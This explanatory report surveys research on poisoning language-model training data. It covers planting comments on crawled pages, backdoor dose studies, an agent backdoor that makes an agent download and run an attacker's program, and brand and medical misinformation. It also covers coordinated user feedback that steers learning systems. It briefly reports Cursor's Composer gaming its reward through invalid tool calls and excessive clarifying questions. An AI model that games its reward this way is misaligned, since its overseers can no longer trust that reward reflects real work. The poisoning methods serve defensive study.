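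Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, gives developers a score with each item for the risk that editors will reverse the latest change, along with information about whoever made the change. A developer could use the score to hold back a suspicious version of the Aldmere article until volunteers have looked at it.

### Commenting on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus used to train the Olmo 3 language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Most of the Common Crawl pages have no trusted original and no community of editors monitoring them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how easily strangers could add text to such pages through comment sections.

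The attacker in their study does not know which pages a crawler will collect or which a developer will keep. The outcome is therefore a matter of probability:

inclusion probability = P(page accepts content) × P(content is captured) × P(content survives filtering).

Each factor applies only to the pages that passed the step before. For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4%. For the second, they took the stored pages, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extraction program that Dolma 3 uses. The planted text came through in 71.9% of cases. Dolma 3's filters then kept 5.5% of those pages. The result is

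0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The filtering had three stages, so the whole calculation for a million crawled pages looks like this.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
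| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Filtering removes most pages for reasons that have little to do with the planted text. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, compared with 5.5% when they replaced the comments with planted ones. The filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words at the bottom of an article rarely change the score much. A language filter that rejects Polish pages, for example, will reject them with or without a planted comment. This may also be why polishing the comment helps an attacker little. When the researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, survival did not improve significantly.

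The 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.13% assumes that somebody comments on every page with a comment system, which nobody could do, so it measures how much of the web is exposed. It is also a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Since filtering removes most pages, the affected share of the finished corpus would be larger than 0.13%.

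How many pages would an attacker need? If p is the inclusion probability, getting n documents into the corpus takes about n/p attempts. Graf and colleagues used n = 250, a number that earlier experiments had found sufficient to plant a backdoor. This gives

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempted pages.

An "attempt" here means a page drawn at random from the crawl. Since 96.6% of such pages have no comment system, only about 6,500 of the 190,000 would accept comments at all. Ordinary spammers could easily comment on that many pages, if the websites let the comments through.

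### What gets lost on the way

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on other people's pages does not work as a way to get text into text datasets. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before scripts fill the advertising slots. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million slots on 330,567 pages.

Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most ad slots then filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents are not part of the page's text. The little text that appeared on the page itself came from the advertising platforms or from stray code, never from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers approve and place among their own articles.

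Paraphrasing training text with a language model removes some kinds of poison much more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while false or biased claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting is a fairly good obstacle to crude backdoors, because a trigger is often an odd string of letters that a paraphrase drops, but it is a poor obstacle to propaganda. In one test the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but its trigger in only 6.7%. This affects the calculation above, since the figure of 250 documents comes from research on backdoors. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, and each document needed its trigger intact, the attacker would have to attempt about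 2.8 million pages instead of 190,000. For a plain false claim, the inclusion probability would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites and their users. They tested the posting step on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. The default settings they used allowed anonymous comments, but many real sites have spam filters or moderators that a stored copy of the page does not show. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages and nothing else changed, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 attempts.

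The calculation also assumes that the comment is already on the page when the crawler arrives. The researchers planted comments in pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A real attacker has to wait for the crawler to come back, which may take months or never happen, and a moderator may delete the comment in the meantime. This would lower the estimate further, by an amount nobody has measured.

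On the other hand, Dolma 3's filters are only one pipeline among many, and some of the others that Zhang and colleagues tested let more text through. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and filters and do not publish the details, so the inclusion probability for a particular model could easily be ten times lower than 0.13%, or several times higher. The study also found that ordinary filters do not separate what a site's owner wrote from what a visitor added underneath, and this finding should hold up better than the 0.13% estimate.

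### Smaller languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia estimate for 35 other languages, and 22 of those editions were easier to frontrun than the English one. The median chance of success was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between copies, so it is easier to predict when the software will reach an article. A few small editions, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, had very low estimates because edits there are too infrequent for the researchers to narrow down the copying times, and their cautious method produces a low estimate when the timing is uncertain. The low estimates therefore don't show that these editions are safe.

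Smaller editions also have fewer people to notice a bad edit. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* reports that only a few hundred active editors maintain the Telugu, Marathi and Tamil editions, although these languages have tens of millions of speakers. Developers depend more on Wikipedia for languages in which other text is scarce. Google trained multilingual BERT, an early language model covering 104 languages, entirely on Wikipedia.

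Quality filters may help somewhat. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026), models trained on filtered Wikipedia text mostly matched or beat models trained on all of it, with the largest gains for the weakest editions. But the study only measured how well the models worked and didn't check whether false claims passed the filters.

Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that has little of it. A thousand planted documents are one in a million in a corpus of a billion documents, but one in a thousand in a corpus of a million. How much this matters depends on whether a model is affected by the share of poisoned documents or by their number. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker needs just as many in a small language as in a large one. Graf and colleagues could not test whether planted text in other languages would survive filtering,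 because the pipeline they used keeps only English.

### Open datasets

Developers of open datasets publish their sources and filtering programs, and usually the finished data. An attacker can therefore see which sites they use and test planted text on the real filters. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that open data shows which languages have little coverage in pretraining and safety training. Earlier studies found that models are more likely to comply with harmful requests in such languages.

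It is less clear how much this openness helps an attacker. The most direct evidence is that attempts to improve planted comments failed even with unlimited trials against the published filters. Knowing the sources could help more than knowing the filters, since an attacker could skip pages that have no chance of inclusion, but Graf and colleagues did not measure this.

Openness helps defenders too, though mainly when they know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues could trace a page of machine-generated gibberish into FineWeb because anyone can search the released dataset. Finding poison that nobody has described yet is much harder, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* cites a proof that some backdoors can't be detected even by people who can inspect the whole model. Keeping the data secret prevents outsiders from doing either kind of search, but it does little to keep planted comments out if the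 data comes from the same public web pages.

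## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

In one large experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a simple backdoor, whether the models had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. To change a finished assistant's opinions or actions, planted text also has to survive post-training, and experiments testing this have had mixed results.

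Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters more as datasets grow. If the attacker needs 0.1% of the tokens, that means 12 million tokens in a dataset of 12 billion, but 11 billion in a dataset of 11 trillion, so a developer could dilute planted text by training on more data. If a fixed number of documents is enough, more data gives no protection, and it even helps the attacker by adding pages on which to plant them. Either could be true, because a larger dataset contains more clean text to counteract the planted text, but developers use larger datasets to train larger models, which learn more from each example.

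### The first experiments measured the share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained five language models from scratch on poisoned text. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by post-training them on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

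Three of the four attacks survived both steps. One was a backdoor that made the model answer with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and aimed to bias the model's answers. Its planted dialogues always preferred one of two products, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After post-training, the models were still biased towards the planted answers on questions they had not been trained on. The largest model told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and invented areas for both states that supported the claim.

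The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. When the trigger appeared, the model often produced incoherent text, but it was no more likely to give a harmful answer than a clean model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that their backdoors survived safety training, but they had inserted them by fine-tuning a finished model, not by poisoning its pretraining data.

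The researchers repeated the gibberish attack with less poison and found that it still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the training data. They could not tell whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For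 each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 documents planted at random positions, using three random seeds for each number of documents, which gives 72 models.

The planted documents taught the gibberish backdoor. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because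 the text was then noticeably degraded.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and every amount of clean data, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. If the share of planted text had decided the outcome, the attack should have been much weaker on the larger model. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

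A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it gives the model almost nothing that contradicts the planted documents. This explanation would not apply in the same way to a false claim about a familiar subject, because clean text on that subject contradicts the claim.

The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. A dataset of 11 trillion tokens is about 42 times larger again, so applying the result to the largest models means extrapolating by about as large a factor as the researchers tested. The figure of 250 is also specific to this backdoor and to documents of this length.

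The estimate that planting 250 comments would take about 190,000 attempts assumes that a comment of 37.5 words has as much effect as a document of 1,680 tokens. If the effect depends on the number of tokens instead, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 250 documents, and at an inclusion probability of 0.13% would have to try to plant comments on about 6.5 million pages. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, which would make the number of documents more important than their length, but they did not test this directly.

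### Other backdoors, and how they fade

The result might have applied only to gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The examples were somewhat less effective when many were packed into the same training step, which is the basis for the idea about successive updates.

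The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught the language-switching backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

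The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results in which the amount of poison needed depends on dataset size roughly as log(log n), where n is the number of examples. For an 80% success rate, the formula implies that a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about a sixth more poison than one of 1,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same measurements, so this one is a poor guide to datasets much smaller or larger than those tested.

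An outsider could reach fine-tuning data by working as a contractor, for example, or by rating a model's answers.

Backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but followed no clear pattern. One test trained the model on five batches of pure poison near the end of a 143,000-batch pretraining run. The backdoor then decayed roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

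A model that trains on new data every day goes live without any later clean training to weaken what its newest material taught it. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the end of fine-tuning, 100 or more poisoned examples worked very well, as long as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, stayed constant. When they lowered the learning rate towards zero over the course of training, the late poison had little effect. A developer who updates a model daily can therefore partly limit the effect of a single day's data by lowering the learning rate, but the model will also learn genuine news more slowly.

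### Does post-training remove it?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say so, though later papers sometimes cite them as showing that backdoors do. They ran only a small simulation, in which answering in German stood in for bad behaviour, and they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The simulation favours the defender because the training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who does not know that a backdoor exists has to rely on ordinary post-training happening to cover that behaviour.

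### Preferences between brands

Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one brand over a rival, which is closer to what a marketer or propagandist might want. They planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

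A clean model with 1.3 billion weights scored 52.5%, while one trained with 0.001% poison scored 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference between the two models fell to 2.3 points. With a hundred times as much poison, the shift was 19.0 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after. The test had only 20 questions per pair of brands, so the remaining shifts could easily be noise.

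These results also bear on whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the dataset matters more, although Graf and colleagues did not use them that way. Multiplying each poison rate by the size of the dataset gives the number of poisoned tokens, which makes it possible to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at rates that differed by a factor of ten.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
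|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million weights, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million weights, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| About 560,000 | 150 million weights, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million weights, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million weights, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

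In all but the second of the four comparisons, the shifts are within two points of each other, so before post-training the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect fairly well and the rate adds little. Model size complicates this result, because the larger models may have learned more from each token, offsetting the dilution. Under either explanation, extra clean data gave little protection against an attacker.

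However, these amounts are much larger than 250 comments. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comment-length passages, all about one pair of brands.

Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 of 19.0 in the largest. Those figures come from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. With the user and assistant labels removed, leaving ordinary prose, the text shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but none of that shift remained afterwards.

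It is unclear why the planted beliefs lasted in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' chatbots but almost vanished here. The earlier models were larger, with up to 7 billion weights, and were post-trained on different data.

### False medical information

In medicine, even a small effect could hurt people. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in the training data of language models for their *Nature Medicine* study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview of medical uses, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

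The researchers also built a check that compares the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. By the same account, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful, so almost one warning in five was a false alarm. The check needs a reliable database of the subject, which exists for much of medicine but not for the news.

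The study's supplement lists how often medical terms occur in The Pile, a public training dataset. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and drug names are among the rarest. If genuine text on a subject weakens the effect of planted claims about it, a few hundred false pages should distort a model's answers about an obscure drug more than its answers about high blood pressure. By the same reasoning, Aldmere's tap water would be an easy target, because hardly anyone writes about it.

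That reasoning is plausible but not well tested. In the brand experiment, the larger datasets presumably contained about ten times as much genuine text about the brands, yet in most comparisons the shift was at most slightly smaller. But the models also differed in size. A conclusive test would keep the model and the planted text the same and vary only the amount of genuine text on the subject.

### Harmful actions by agents

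An agent is a model that carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in an agent can do more direct harm than a bad answer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

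They compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, and ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the success rate of a single attempt at the end.

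| Trigger and model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
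| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Hu and colleagues chose the measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The last column is the better guide to the chance that a particular request goes wrong. Even by that measure, the largest model ran the harmful command about half the time when the trigger was ordinary text.

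The rates jumped after supervised fine-tuning, although that stage contained no poisoned data. A model fresh from pretraining has not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so the test cannot reveal a backdoor it has absorbed. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which made the backdoor visible. Preference optimisation then barely changed the rates, and reinforcement learning reduced them modestly at most.

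Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary-text trigger, the final figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Results also depended on how the researchers wrote the planted documents. They used two methods, and the table shows the more effective one. With the other, the largest model reached only 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than the gibberish experiment, planting about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. They tested lower rates with the rare string and the largest model, in a single training run each. The final success rate was 0.8% when 0.01% of the documents were poisoned, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The researchers attributed the better result at the smaller dose to noise. Without the trigger, the agent never ran the command on the same tasks. So 2,500 documents still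 had a faint effect, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that 250 documents could reliably make an agent do something harmful.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas in the brand experiment post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. The amount of poison does not explain Hu and colleagues' result, since all three of their models trained on the same number of planted documents. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The two experiments may have differed because they planted different kinds of behaviour. Clean post-training data has no examples containing the trigger, so it does not correct the model's response to it, but its many ordinary questions and answers could weaken a one-sided preference. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and all the models were much smaller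 than today's leading assistants.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### What theory predicts about scale

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how planted text affects a model's general quality, not whether a backdoor works. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

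Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1,

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and the two P terms are the perplexities of a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one. In their own training runs, with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, the increase roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ. The exponent a says how fast the damage shrinks as the share of poison falls. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. If a is 2, it does a hundredth.

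Standard assumptions lead to an exponent of 2. They are that training has found the best weights for clean text and that the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added. A small share ε of poison then moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the best weights, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues proved this, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and over the course of training, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

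They propose that the cause is rare examples with a very large influence. To study this, they solved a simplified regression model in which each example carries information about one of many features. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples, and sets the limit at the level that does the least harm overall. A number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The theory gives two exponents:

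- a = q/(q + 2) when the number of examples per feature stays fixed;
- a = 2 − 2/q when there is ample data for every feature.

For q = 2 these exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when data is scarce and 100 when it is ample. When data is scarce, each feature has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can distort it badly. Less poison means that fewer features are hit, but each of those is distorted just as much. With ample data, every feature receives some poison, but clean examples outweigh it. For q below about 1.24, the scarce case is instead the less fragile one. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents. Whether real language models behave this way for the same reason depends on assumptions about their training that the researchers call hypotheses.

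Halder and colleagues did not measure whether backdoors worked, so their theory neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 250 documents. But a backdoor resembles their case of scarce clean data. Clean data contains no information about the trigger, so a few planted examples can determine what the model learns about it.

In theory, the same 250 planted documents should do less damage to general quality in a larger dataset. Between the 600-million-weight and 13-billion-weight models of Souly and colleagues, the share of poison fell by a factor of about 22. If C and a stayed the same, the damage would fall by a factor of about 5 with an exponent of 1/2, and by 22 with an exponent of 1. These factors are only rough, because both C and a increased with model size in the training runs. The predicted direction is consistent with the experiments, in which small amounts of poison barely changed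 benchmark scores. The damage to general quality can therefore depend on the share of poison even though a backdoor's success depends on the number of documents. A developer who relies on general quality tests would be even less likely to notice the 250 documents in a larger dataset, although the backdoor would be just as strong.

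## How can users steer a system that learns from them?

Users can steer a system that learns from their behaviour by all responding to the same thing in the same way. Accepted suggestions, ratings and complaints can all become rewards, which are numbers that determine which of the model's actions training makes more likely. In experiments, groups that supplied less than 1% of the training data changed what a model did, but these experiments all used researchers' own copies of models, not live commercial systems.

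Users who give feedback mostly score text the model wrote, so they can only strengthen or weaken things it already does at least occasionally, whereas someone who plants text on a web page writes the words the model learns from.

### From a keystroke to a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on how programmers react to them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

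0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

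Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to Jackson and colleagues, the editor records how users respond, usually within an hour of an edit, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. Because the cycle takes about five hours, nearly all the feedback concerns the version that the next update will change. Feedback on older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

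Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Cursor trains its models only partly on live feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training of a later version, which used simulated coding tasks and rewarded code quality rather than user reactions.

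### Two faults in the reward

Composer twice learned to earn more reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

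In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer could avoid any penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

No user attacked the system in either case. Training found the faults because it tries a huge number of variations and strengthens whatever scores well. An outsider would have more trouble finding such a fault, since they cannot see the reward function or run millions of trials against it.

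But a group of users could steer a model even if the software had no fault. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can't cheat for long in live training, because real users complain, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Coordinated users break that condition by pretending to want something they don't. They might also be harder to notice than a fault. The fall in editing showed up across all of Composer's work, whereas a campaign to make it favour one software library might not change any figure that Cursor monitors.

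### A group that agrees on a pattern

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group of users must be to steer a classifier, a program that assigns labels to data. In one example, a job platform's software reads freelancers' résumés and predicts their skills. The members of a group all put the same unusual mark in their résumés and, if they can, attach the same skill label to them. They succeed if the trained classifier then gives that label to résumés that contain the mark.

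For a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, the probability of success S has a guaranteed minimum:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ.

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the probability that an ordinary record contains the pattern by chance. Δ is the largest lead, between 0 and 1, that any other label has over the group's label in ordinary data containing the pattern. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, gives a simpler version that assumes the worst case, Δ = 1.

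If the group supplies 500 of a platform's 100,000 records, α is 0.5%. When one ordinary record in 10,000 contains the pattern, about 10 of the other 99,500 will have it, and the worst-case bound is 1 − 10/500, or 98%. When one ordinary record in 100 contains the pattern, about 995 will have it, and the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

The group's share of the data matters here only because the pattern also occurs naturally. If it never did, ξ would be zero and even a tiny group would be certain to succeed. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share when clean text hardly ever contained the trigger. However, the theory assumes that the developer's software works from the data's exact distribution, whereas a real model needs a certain number of examples before it learns a pattern at all.

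Real classifiers also fall short of the ideal, which weakens the guarantee. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the result with Δ replaced by ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε measures how far the classifier is from optimal. (In August 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected how their own analysis handled this error.)

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés, using 25,000 for training. When members could change both text and label, the group controlled the classifier's output with fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, they could reliably get the skill onto the list of predictions but not to the top. Longer training made the classifier easier to steer.

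### Mistakes and free riders

Those experiments assumed that every member followed the instructions exactly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé test with members who used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong place. In some conditions, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%.

A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than a group with 0.5% of the data and 40% of its members making mistakes. The larger group still had more members who made no mistakes (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so the mistakes seem to have done active harm, beyond reducing the number of useful résumés. Karan and colleagues note that infiltrators could have the same effect as confused members. *Sync or Sink* also extends the theory to rival groups with different aims. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with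 Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers rival groups too.

Recruiting people is also difficult. Suppose each member gives up c to take part, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit S. A self-interested person joins only if S − c > γS, or S > c/(1 − γ). If people who stay out get nearly the full benefit, almost nobody has a reason to join. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies collective action against developers who train with a privacy technique that adds noise, lists this free riding among the classical obstacles.

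Both problems are much smaller for one person who controls hundreds of accounts, because a program can follow instructions exactly and nobody has to be persuaded. The theory may therefore describe a determined manipulator better than the loosely organised workers it was meant to help.

### Promoting a song

Recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, learn continually from what users play and save. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by each adding one song to a playlist. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on a million playlists from Spotify. They measured success by amplification,

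(S(α) − S(0))/α,

where S is the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommends the song and α is the share of playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means that the song appears in recommendations as often as in the training data.

With as few as 60 playlists, the fans achieved an amplification of up to 25, which was 40 times what an average song with the same number of appearances received. The effect depended heavily on where they placed the song in each playlist, and always using the same position had little effect. The gain was still small in absolute terms. Sixty playlists in a million are 0.006%, so an amplification of 25 would put the song in the recommendations for about one playlist in 670.

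The other recommendations hardly changed. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. A service that monitored only overall recommendation accuracy would probably not notice the campaign.

Some steering of this kind might improve the service. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) simulated a majority of users who deliberately gave high ratings to an item that a badly served minority liked. The system learned the minority's tastes better, as long as the ratings were high enough to register but not so high that the system misidentified majority users as members of the minority. A developer who blocked all coordinated ratings would also block these helpful ones.

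### Votes that change an assistant

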